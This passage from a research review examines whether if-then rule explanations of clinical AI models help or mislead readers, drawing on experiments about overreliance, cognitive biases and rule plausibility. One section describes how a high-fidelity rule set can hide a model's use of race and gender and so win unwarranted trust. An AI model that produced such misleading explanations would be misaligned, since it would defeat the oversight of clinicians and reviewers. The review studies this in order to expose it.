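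Van der Waa and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand for a fictitious system that followed six fixed rules. In the first experiment, the system advised a higher dose if the person had slept less than six hours or the temperature was above 26 degrees, and a lower dose if the person planned more than 17 minutes of exercise. Three other factors, including mood, had no effect. The explanations therefore described the system correctly, so any mistakes readers made cannot be due to poor fidelity.

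Participants first worked through 18 situations, each with three factors and the system's advice. Two of the groups also saw an explanation with each situation, but nobody told them to study the explanations. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor that would decide it. Finally, they rated their understanding of the system on eight statements.

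People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the deciding factor than people who had seen examples or no explanation. The effect was large, with differences between the groups accounting for about 41 per cent of the variation in scores. People who had seen examples did no better than those who had seen no explanation. People who had seen rules also rated their understanding significantly higher than those who had seen no explanation did.

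But the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the system's advice. There was also almost no correlation between how well participants felt they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice (−0.007, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Rules therefore improved two of the three measures. Readers who felt better informed had learned which factor mattered, so their sense of understanding was not entirely false. It becomes false if they take it to mean they know what the system will do next.

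Van der Waa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rules did not help with prediction, with different implications for medicine. One is that the advice was too intuitive. People without explanations already named the right factor in nearly 70 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent by chance, so common sense may have been enough to predict the advice too. If so, rules could not have helped much in this experiment, but they might help more with a less predictable model.

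The participants gave the other reason. Most of those who had seen rules or examples said afterwards that they found them difficult to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Someone who knows that exercise lowers blood sugar can work out what a sensible system would do after a long walk, but reading only "more than 17 minutes" gives them a number to remember without the reason behind it.

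The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit for prediction. With 15 people in each group, comparing two groups would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. The result is still evidence that rules help lay people much less with predicting a system than with naming a factor.

### Does the extra confidence change what people do?

In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 other people a system that was wrong a third of the time. Some of its thresholds were too high. For example, it did not count exercise under 20 minutes, when the correct threshold was 17. Participants first practiced on 18 situations, choosing a dose and finding out whether they were right, so they could learn when the system made mistakes. They then made 30 decisions with the system's advice, and two of the three groups again had explanations.

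A reader who understood the rules could have used them to catch the errors. If the rule on the screen set the exercise threshold at 20 minutes, but she had learned from practice that 18 minutes already called for a lower dose, she could overrule the system for a person who planned to exercise for 18. Defenders of explanations hope clinicians will make this kind of check.

People given rules, examples or no explanation did not differ significantly in how many correct decisions they made, but those given rules or examples followed the advice more often than those given no explanation. For rules, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it depended on leaving out one participant in the rule group who had followed the advice just a third of the time. The effect of examples was much clearer.

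Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure counted right and wrong advice together, so this takes an extra step. Suppose explanations raised the share of advice that people followed by 10 percentage points and left their share of correct decisions unchanged. Let r be the rise for right advice and w the rise for wrong advice. Two-thirds of the advice was right, so

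2/3 r + 1/3 w = 10.

There were only two possible doses, so following right advice always produced a correct decision and following wrong advice always produced an error. If correct decisions did not change, then

2/3 r − 1/3 w = 0.

Solving gives r = 7.5 and w = 15, so people would have followed right advice 7.5 points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often. Whenever explanations raise the rate of following by more than they raise the rate of correct decisions, people must be accepting more wrong advice. In the experiment, correct decisions rose slightly with explanations, but the rise could easily have been chance. The conclusion is therefore plausible for rules but far from certain, and experiments on clinicians' overreliance are better evidence for medicine.

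Participants were also poor judges of their own ability to spot the system's errors. Their ratings of this ability did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made. On average, they estimated the system's accuracy at 74.8 per cent, when it was 66.7 per cent.

### Checking a rule is easier than understanding a model

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested whether people can at least use the rules they read. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a decision set (a collection of if-then lines) and a recommendation, and had to judge whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The recommendation was a meal in half of the experiments and medicine for the alien's symptoms in the other half. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could answer from medical knowledge.

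Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. About a quarter did not meet the entry criteria, nearly all because they made mistakes in the practice questions. The researchers suspect that many of these people were rushing to collect their payment. Excluding them makes the results better than the public's would be.

Longer sets mainly took people more time to use. In the medical version, each additional line added about 3.3 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so a set of ten lines took some 26 seconds longer than a set of two. People also liked longer sets less. Accuracy changed little, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed and people slowed down, which a nurse responding to an alarm may not be able to do.

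The way the rules introduced new terms mattered more than Narayanan and colleagues had expected. Some rule sets defined a term on one line and used it on another, as a ventilator screen might define "acidosis" as a pH below 7.30 and then give a rule for patients with acidosis. Participants preferred rules that spelled out the condition each time and were faster with them, by almost 12 seconds in the medical version, even though the lines were longer. Shortening a rule with a defined term may therefore make it slower to use.

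This kind of checking tests only whether users understand the rule. A clinician can confirm that 22 breaths a minute follows from "carbon dioxide above 55 and pH below 7.30" even if the rule completely misdescribes the model. Evidence that users can apply a rule correctly therefore shows only that it is readable, which the German physicians never doubted.

### What readers add to an explanation

Even a correct explanation leaves out most of the model, and readers may fill in the rest themselves. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they do. Its 200 participants, all in the United Kingdom, saw explanations of models that estimated a person's risk of a chronic disease. Of these participants, 79 per cent had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

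Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of each input's overall importance, a coloured map of how the prediction changed with two inputs, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For half of the participants the model was a small decision tree, drawn as a diagram, and for the others it was a logistic regression, shown as an equation with a table of its weights. Nobody saw if-then sentences, so the tree diagram is the closest match to the German rule. All the explanations described their models correctly.

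For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart showed whether glucose was the most important input, but its bars did not indicate direction, so it did not show whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

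When the explanation settled the question, people answered correctly 85 per cent of the time with the map, 68 per cent with the importance chart, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. They did much worse when the explanation left the question open. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39 per cent recognised that they could not tell, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three answers at random. "Impossible to infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

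Participants found the map and the importance chart easiest to understand and scored highest on them, but they were also more likely to read too much into them than into the counterfactual. For the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who saw that they could not. This is close to the "'false' sense of security" that the physician described, although the explanations and readers were different.

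Participants tended to assume that the input at the top of the decision tree was the most important one, which need not be true. The coronary heart disease paper described earlier drew a similar conclusion from the first split of its surrogate, so people who build models can make this mistake too. Participants also recognised the gaps less often with explanations of the decision tree than with explanations of the logistic regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret explanations of a model that looks easy to understand.

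That could be a problem for if-then rules, which look even easier. But they might also have the opposite effect. A reader who sees a whole tree has some reason to believe she has seen everything, whereas one rule about one patient might prompt her to ask about the others. We can't tell from Xuan and colleagues' results which reaction is more common.

### A rule set that hides the reason for distrust

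The readers in that study misread honest explanations. Because inputs are often correlated, a manufacturer could also choose an explanation that closely matches the model but leaves out the input that would worry the reader.

Suppose a hospital's model recommends early specialist care only for patients with private insurance. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have private insurance, and 490 of these had a health check in the past year. Only 10 of the other 500 did. The rule "if the patient had a health check in the past year, then recommend specialist care" agrees with the model on 490 patients in each group, a fidelity of 98 per cent. A doctor who reads the rule will think the model uses a vaguely medical criterion and will have no reason to suspect that it uses insurance.

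She will also predict badly if circumstances change. If the hospital starts to offer free health checks and all 500 uninsured patients have one, the rule will predict yes for all of them and the model will still predict no. Fidelity will fall from 98 to 49 per cent, although the model has not changed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a misleading explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly. If two inputs always have the same value and the model uses one of them, an explanation that mentions only the other will always give the same output as the model. They then tested, on law students who knew something about bail decisions (whether to release a defendant before trial), whether such explanations change people's trust in a model.

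Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 students which information a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail time and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and failures to appear. The model was itself a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to one group as it was.

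They also fitted three other rule sets to the model's outputs. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of these explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race and gender and the record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
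| Rules with the record only | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, but those who saw race or gender in the rules rejected it, and most of the others accepted it. The students also saw fidelity figures, but these would not have helped them, because the most misleading rule set had higher fidelity than one that misled fewer people. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

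Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough. One more person in favour would have doubled the figure for the model itself. But the difference between about one in ten and nearly nine in ten is too large to be explained by a few unusual answers. In a separate test, six students could question the model through several rule sets, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted it.

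The students knew the task but were still misled. They could recognise a bad reason, but the misleading rules contained only reasons they approved of. An intensive-care consultant would be in the same position if a ventilator rule mentioned carbon dioxide and pH but the network was actually responding to the brand of the blood gas machine.

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately changed the algorithm to leave out race and gender. An honest engineer could end up with a similar rule set by accident, because different rules can match a model equally well and most methods choose between them by fidelity and length. She might also prefer the version that looks more sensible to the doctors who test it. If clinicians' approval decides which explanation a hospital gets, the process will favour rules based on reasons clinicians already believe in.

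### From the experiments to a clinical screen

Two findings come from studies of rules. Rules made lay people feel that they understood a system and helped them name the deciding factor, but did not detectably improve their predictions. Rules that left out a model's objectionable inputs led people with relevant training to trust the model. The other findings come from studies of other kinds of explanation. With attributions, people's confidence fell sharply after a test. With importance charts, tree diagrams and equations, people who misread the explanation can be more confident than those who don't.

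If-then rules probably have a similar effect, since they also mention a few inputs and leave out the rest. But unlike attributions, rules contain thresholds, which readers can use to make predictions. Someone who had studied rules for Chromik and colleagues' loan model might have answered more than three of the eight questions correctly.

None of these experiments asked readers how complicated they thought the model was, so the German physicians' premise that a short rule makes a model look simple remains a plausible assumption.

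The insulin rules also described their system exactly, whereas a rule extracted from a neural network only approximates it. Such a rule can mislead readers in ways that an average score hides. A nurse who memorised the three-leaf tree from the earlier example would correctly predict the model's output for 88 patients in 100 and could fairly claim to understand it. Among patients with chronic lung disease, she would feel just as sure but be right for only 40 in 100.

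Clinicians' own knowledge makes the test harder to interpret. An experienced ventilation nurse might predict most recommendations correctly because she knows what a sensible system would do, even if she learned nothing from the rule. Researchers would need to show the rule to only half of the nurses and compare the two groups' predictions. They would also need to include enough patients with lung disease or asthma to score the predictions for those patients separately. Finally, they would need to ask the nurses how sure they were of each answer before telling them the result.

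## Do readers mistake a model's rules for medical knowledge?

A nurse could understand a ventilator model perfectly and still come to believe something false about patients. Suppose she knows that the system always recommends 22 breaths a minute when carbon dioxide is above 55 mmHg and blood pH is below 7.30. This rule describes only what the program does, but she might conclude that patients with those values do best on 22 breaths a minute, which is a medical claim. The German physicians worried that users would make such claims without noticing.

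### From the model to the patient

With a model that predicts outcomes, a reader may turn "the model predicts death when A and B hold" into "A and B cause death". With a model that recommends treatment, "the model recommends X when A and B hold" can become "patients with A and B should get X". For the ventilator rule, the conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The rule matches the model, so the model really does recommend 22 breaths under these conditions.
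2. The model matches the data, so patients with these values who got 22 breaths did better than similar patients who got another rate.
3. The association is causal. They did better because of the 22 breaths and not because, for example, the hospitals that used this rate also had more nurses.
4. It holds for this patient, who may have severe asthma when most of the others did not.

The if-then sentence on the screen shows none of these steps. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, warn about the third in particular. Explanations of a model rest on correlations, some of which arise by chance, and clinicians may mistake them for causes. Their argument is about explanations in general, and they did not test it on readers of rules.

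Even if each step is fairly safe, the conclusion may not be. Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes evidence that people often judge the chance of several things being true together by averaging the separate chances. A nurse who did this would be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, when she should be only about 66 per cent sure that the steps behind it are all true.

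### Why the asthma rule was dangerous

Caruana and colleagues described a learned rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The rule came from a project that compared prediction methods, and Gregory Cooper, Caruana and others published the comparison in 1997. Invented figures for 10,000 pneumonia patients show how such a rule can fit the records and still kill patients if doctors act on it.

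| Patients | Number | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |

Six per cent of the patients with asthma died, against 10 per cent of the others, so the rule "if the patient has asthma, then the risk of death is lower" is true of these records. It could also describe the model exactly. But it is false as medical knowledge, because intensive care, not asthma, lowered the risk.

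If a hospital believed the rule and gave all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, and 24 per cent of them died, there would be 240 deaths instead of 60. The real number would probably be higher, since the 100 patients whom doctors had chosen for ordinary care were presumably the mildest cases.

An accurate version of the rule would be, "Patients with asthma died less often when doctors treated them as they did at these hospitals." Few people would send a patient home after reading that. The short version leaves out the treatment, and a reader with no clinical training has no reason to think of it. She could even think of a sensible explanation for the rule, such as that people with asthma watch their breathing and may see a doctor sooner, so perhaps they get antibiotics earlier. She will then find the rule easier to believe and remember.

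People with clinical knowledge spotted the flaw, but only because they could read the rule. The case therefore supports either showing rules or leaving them out, depending on who reads them.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar divide among people with medical training. In a diagnostic task, medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, explaining the results, says experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them." However, the comparison was about whether people followed advice, not whether they came to believe a general rule.

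Experience also protects clinicians better against some false rules than others. The asthma rule had the direction of the effect wrong, which any doctor could notice. The ventilator rule has a plausible direction, since faster breathing does remove carbon dioxide, but a nurse might wrongly learn its threshold of 55 mmHg. She probably has no firm belief about whether 55 is better than 50 or 60, so her experience gives her little to check it against.

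### Biases that affect how people read rules

Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty cognitive biases that could distort how people read rules learned from data. They describe such rules by their confidence and support. Confidence is the share of cases meeting a rule's conditions in which its conclusion is also true. Support is the number or share of all cases in which the conditions and the conclusion both hold. Confidence resembles the precision of an extracted rule, but it measures agreement with the data rather than with a model's output.

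One bias is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The longer description fits Linda better, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

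Kliegr and colleagues suggest that readers may prefer a rule that fits their picture of a typical case to one that predicts better. For example, a nurse may find "If the patient is old, frail and confused, then the risk is high" more convincing than "If blood urea is above 11, then the risk is high" because the first describes a familiar kind of patient, even if the second predicts better.

People can also misread "and". In one experiment, participants shaded diagrams to show what they thought the Linda sentence meant, and about a quarter shaded everyone in either group instead of only those in both. Suppose that, of 1,000 ventilated patients, 150 have carbon dioxide above 55, 120 have a pH below 7.30 and 80 have both. A nurse who made this mistake would apply the rule to 190 patients (150 + 120 − 80) instead of 80.

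Readers are probably unlikely to misread the "and" in the ventilator rule, because it joins two full statements, as in "carbon dioxide is above 55 and pH is below 7.30". Kliegr and colleagues cite research in which this sentence structure removed the ambiguity of "and". Shortening the rule to "patients with high carbon dioxide and low pH" could bring the ambiguity back.

Readers also tend to pay too little attention to how few cases support a rule. Suppose one rule was right for 9 of the 10 patients who met its conditions, and another was right for 160 of 200. The first looks better because its confidence is 90 per cent and the second's is 80 per cent. But with only ten patients, the first rule's true figure could plausibly lie between 60 and 98 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For the second rule, the range is 74 to 85 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman found that psychologists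 who knew statistics also neglected sample size, so medical training is unlikely to prevent this mistake.

Engineers can test rules from Anchors on any number of simulated patients, which adds a complication that Kliegr and colleagues do not discuss. A screen could accurately show that the model gave the same output for 1,920 of 2,000 simulated patients who met a rule's conditions, even if only three real patients in the hospital's records had ever met them. The large number would make the rule look well supported, but it would be almost worthless as evidence about medicine.

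Staff on a ward may see the same rule every day, and this repetition may make them more likely to believe it. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated statements in several sessions. The repeated statements became more believable, whether they were true or false, while the others became slightly less so. Some studies have found that this effect disappears when people know whether a statement is true. If so, repetition would not make a nurse who knows that asthma patients need slower breathing believe a rule that contradicts this, but it could still make her more likely to believe thresholds she has no opinion about.

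People also confuse a rule with its reverse. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate the difference with "if trunk, then elephant", which is useful for recognising elephants but gives little other information about them. In one study of this mistake, about half of the participants mostly gave the probability for the reverse of the rule they were asked about. A resident may know that the system recommends 22 breaths a minute for patients with high carbon dioxide and low pH. If the system makes the same recommendation for another patient, the resident may assume that this patient has both, without checking the blood gases.

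Nearly all of this evidence comes from general psychology. Kliegr and colleagues extend the results to rules by argument, and they call for experiments to check whether the biases affect people who read learned rules. They cite tests on such rules for only two of the effects described here: the misreading of "and" and the neglect of support. The conjunction fallacy, the effect of repetition and the confusion of a rule with its reverse remain plausible guesses about what happens in clinical practice.

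### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Researchers usually assume that people find shorter rules easier to accept. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) tested this assumption on learned rules, using almost 3,000 judgments from 390 paid online workers.

Algorithms generated 158 pairs of rules about four subjects: which mushrooms are poisonous, how many people die in traffic accidents in a country, how good life is in a city, and how well critics rate a film. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that covered the same or a similar number of cases. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They were told that the rules might be wrong and that they did not have to check the facts.

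Participants showed no overall preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they weakly preferred longer ones. In some experiments participants saw only the rules, while in another they also saw each rule's confidence and support. Kliegr and colleagues cite the results as evidence that people neglect support when they read learned rules.

The participants were not clinicians, and only the rules about poisonous mushrooms had anything to do with health. But Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people could follow a rule without being able to tell reliably whether it was true. A patient's relative or a data scientist without clinical training is in the same position when reading a ventilator rule.

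Such readers have to rely on what sounds right, which can be a poor guide. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples from an earlier study, all of them rules that were good at separating pleasant cities from unpleasant ones. People gave a high rating to the rule that a city with many events has a high quality of life. They gave a low rating to one that required at least one music recording and at least 22 companies or other organisations, which didn't sound like a reason for a city to be pleasant.

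This matters when designers adjust the length of a medical rule. Adding conditions can make an extracted rule more faithful to its model, but a rule with four conditions may look at least as much like medical knowledge as a rule with two. Most of the clinicians in Brown and colleagues' survey wanted shorter rules on the screen, but this does not mean that they believe shorter rules more. Their preference could reflect how little time they have to read.

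### What clinicians did

To test whether the rules changed what those clinicians believed about patients, Brown and colleagues asked them to list the five measurements they thought were the most important signs that a patient was at high risk. Participants could change their list after each explanation. The question was about the patient, not how the neural network worked, so any change meant that the explanation of a model had affected a medical judgment.

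After reading a rule, participants changed the rank of 0.68 measurements on average, compared with 0.81 after an attribution explanation and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Since every altered list contained at least one change, the average of 0.68 means that participants left the list unchanged after at least 32 per cent of the rules.

This kind of influence can be good or bad. A rule that mentions extra oxygen may remind a physician of a measurement she had overlooked in the table. Another rule may persuade her to move a normal heart rate up the list just because the model happened to use it. Brown and colleagues did not define a correct ranking, so we cannot tell from their figures which changes were improvements. They also had no group that reconsidered the list without an explanation, and some people would probably have changed their minds anyway.

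Participants did not clearly notice the influence. When they later rated how much the rules had affected their view of which measurements mattered, their average rating was 0.23 on a scale from −2 to +2, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13). If clinicians pick up beliefs from a model's rules, asking them whether they have done so may miss some of the effect.

A second study bears more directly on whether clinicians can unlearn a false belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

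Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so its true effectiveness was the difference, 50 points. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

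| True effectiveness | AI's label | Share given the drug | Judged effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 |
| 50 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 |
| 0 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 |
| 0 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians thought that the drug worked better in patients labelled "highly sensitive", although the outcomes they saw contradicted this. Their treatment choices partly hid the contradiction. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who noticed only that more of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered would think the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70 per cent of whom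 recovered in both.

As in the pneumonia records, treatment depended on beliefs about the patients, which distorted the results. A false rule on a hospital screen could go uncorrected in the same way. If staff give 22 breaths a minute to nearly everyone who meets the rule's conditions, they will rarely see how such patients do at 16.

The study had no group without AI labels, so some of the physicians' belief that the useless drug worked may have had nothing to do with AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. But the labels account for the difference between the groups, since the patients were otherwise alike. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable for a disease nobody had heard of, and that the physicians probably assumed someone had validated the system. An intensive-care nurse knows much more about ventilation than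 these physicians could know about an invented syndrome.

More importantly, nobody in the study saw a rule or any other explanation. "Highly sensitive to the treatment" was already a medical claim, whereas a ventilator rule describes a model, and a reader first has to mistake it for a medical claim. The experiments therefore support only the later part of the physicians' worry, that a clinician who already holds a false belief might keep it despite contrary evidence.

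None of the experiments described so far measured whether clinicians remember a false rule from a model and apply it to later patients. Brown and colleagues recorded changes of opinion within a single survey, and Vinas and colleagues asked for judgments right after the last patient's outcome. The belief that clinicians will remember and apply such rules is reasonable, but it still rests on general psychology and these two related results.

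### Comparing a model's rules with a clinical protocol

Hospitals could look for false rules before anyone learns them. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, propose a way to measure how far a model's rules depart from those that clinicians already follow. They tested it on a public data set of 768 women from the Pima people of North America, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. Their protocol, which other researchers had derived from public health guidelines, had two rules:

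- If body mass index is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126 mg/dL, then predict diabetes.
- If body mass index is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100 mg/dL, then predict no diabetes.

Sirocchi and colleagues trained one kind of neural network only on the data, and a second kind on both the data and the protocol, by counting errors 2.5 times as heavily for patients whom the protocol classified correctly. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.2 per cent for the first and 76.5 per cent for the second. But among the patients whom the protocol classified correctly, the first network was right for 90 per cent and the second for 97 per cent. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not see that the first network misclassified one in ten of the patients whom the protocol's two simple rules classified correctly.

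They then used a decision tree to extract between 2 and 12 rules from each network. To compare these rules with the protocol, they split each measurement into ranges at every threshold that appears in any of the rules. For each patient, they took the rule that applied from each set and checked, for each range, whether both rules allowed it or both excluded it.

Suppose an extracted rule predicts diabetes when body mass index is at least 27 and glucose is at least 126. Thresholds at 25, 27 and 30 divide body mass index into four ranges, and the extracted rule and the protocol agree on all of them except 27 to 30. They also agree on all three glucose ranges, so their similarity is 6/7, or 86 per cent.

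The rules from the network that had learned from the protocol matched it more closely, however many rules the researchers extracted. No clinicians took part, so the study does not show that readers would form fewer false beliefs from these rules. It does offer a practical way to filter rules, by checking them against a protocol. A protocol for sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care would have conflicted with a rule classifying them as low-risk, and a program could have flagged the conflict without waiting for a doctor to notice it.

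The filter is less useful for patients the protocol doesn't cover. These two rules make no prediction for a woman with a body mass index of 27, and Sirocchi and colleagues left such patients out of the comparison. The score also treats narrow and wide ranges as equally important, which they plan to change.

The protocol also needs checking, because its limits of 100 and 126 mg/dL are the usual ones for glucose after an overnight fast, while the data set records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, when anything below 140 is normal. A woman with a body mass index of 31 and a two-hour glucose of 130 would meet the protocol's rule for diabetes even though her test result was normal. If a network had learned a threshold of 140, its rule would have scored lower in the comparison because the difference would have counted as a departure from medical knowledge.

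## Do explanations make medical decisions better or worse?

A nurse's misreading of a ventilator rule harms a patient only if it changes the patient's treatment. To learn whether explanations improve treatment, researchers need to compare clinicians who see only a recommendation with clinicians who see the same recommendation and an explanation. They also need to score clinicians' decisions separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, because an explanation that leads clinicians to follow good advice may also lead them to follow bad advice.

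Few experiments do all of this. Only one of those described here gave clinicians anything like if-then rules, so the others are indirect evidence.

### How an average can hide new errors

Suppose a system gives the right recommendation for 900 of 1,000 patients. One group of clinicians sees only the recommendation, and another also sees a rule. The table shows how many correct decisions each group makes.

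| What clinicians see | Right advice (900 patients) | Wrong advice (100 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 720 (80%) | 50 (50%) | 770 |
| Recommendation and rule | 792 (88%) | 30 (30%) | 822 |

Showing the rule raises average accuracy from 77.0 to 82.2 per cent, but it also raises errors on wrong advice from 50 to 70. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would add the rule to its screens.

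That might still be the right choice, since the rule prevents 72 errors and adds 20. But if each added error did four times as much harm as each prevented one, the rule would cause more harm (20 × 4 = 80) than it prevented (72). An error that leaves a patient with asthma unable to breathe out fully could easily be that much worse than one that leaves a patient breathing slightly too slowly.

The result also depends on how good the system is. The rule gains 8 percentage points when the advice is right and loses 20 when it is wrong. If p is the share of right advice, the rule raises average accuracy only if

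8p > 20(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 20/28, or about 71 per cent. The same rule would help with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time and do damage with one that is right 65 per cent of the time.

Measuring how explanations affect decisions when the advice is wrong takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers need nearly 400 wrong-advice decisions in each group. If the system is wrong one time in ten, that means nearly 4,000 decisions per group. Experimenters therefore often make the advice wrong in about a third of cases, which probably makes participants more suspicious than they would be of a real system that rarely fails.

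Reviews suggest that researchers seldom look for this kind of harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured how explanations of image-reading systems affected decision-making. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect and one a negative effect. Only six studies measured safety, with two reporting positive results and two negative. Another review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, covers 20 studies, none of which checked whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

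### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, came closest to testing rules on clinicians. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients with major depression. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1), and each clinician got the score of the drug they chose.

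Every clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without a recommendation and 12 with one that supposedly came from a learned model but was actually set by the researchers. Eight recommendations were the experts' top choice, and four were poor choices, such as venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged his heart. The screen always listed five drugs, and for a wrong recommendation the researchers changed only the top one, so clinicians could still see reasonable alternatives below it.

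Jacobs and colleagues combined the recommendations with four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation;
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, which is close to an attribution explanation;
- prescribing rules of thumb that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

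Two experts in psychiatric drugs wrote the rules of thumb from their own knowledge. These were general medical rules, not rules extracted from a model.

Without any recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. The table gives their scores with one.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
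| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the patient features scored significantly lower than they did with no recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations don't solve overreliance and can make it worse.

The evidence that explanations make decisions worse is weaker than it looks, because the study compared wrong advice plus the features with no advice. Most of the fall in the score came from the wrong advice itself, which lowered it from 0.357 to 0.298. Adding the features lowered it by another 0.036, which was not statistically significant.

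The rules of thumb had the best score with wrong advice, 0.029 above the recommendation alone, but this difference could easily be chance too, because each figure in that column could be off by about 0.05 in either direction. So the experiment gives no good evidence that rules either protected clinicians from wrong advice or misled them.

Even a clear benefit would have been hard to apply to the German ventilator screen. The rules of thumb gave reasons for and against a drug, so a clinician could use one to reject the recommendation, but an extracted rule always ends in the model's recommendation. If the ventilator model wrongly recommends 22 breaths a minute for a patient with severe asthma, the rule will only support this, and the nurse has to notice for herself that the rule leaves out the airways. In this respect an extracted rule is more like the list of patient features, which also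 gave a few facts supporting the recommendation.

The clinicians rated how helpful each recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Wrong advice explained with patient features led to the worst choices, but clinicians rated it 3.48, slightly higher than wrong advice presented any other way. Their confidence also hardly changed between conditions.

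Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning followed the advice less often. Those who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for those who were "extremely familiar". Picking one of the 24 drugs at random would match the recommendation about 4 per cent of the time. The more familiar clinicians also made worse choices overall, so the result is not good evidence that training in AI protects people. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and paid them with a $20 gift card, so some of the self-described experts may not have been reading carefully.

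### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), found much larger differences between the effects of right and wrong advice about skin disease. The study tested heat maps, similar images and written explanations, but no if-then rules. Nature Medicine published it on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

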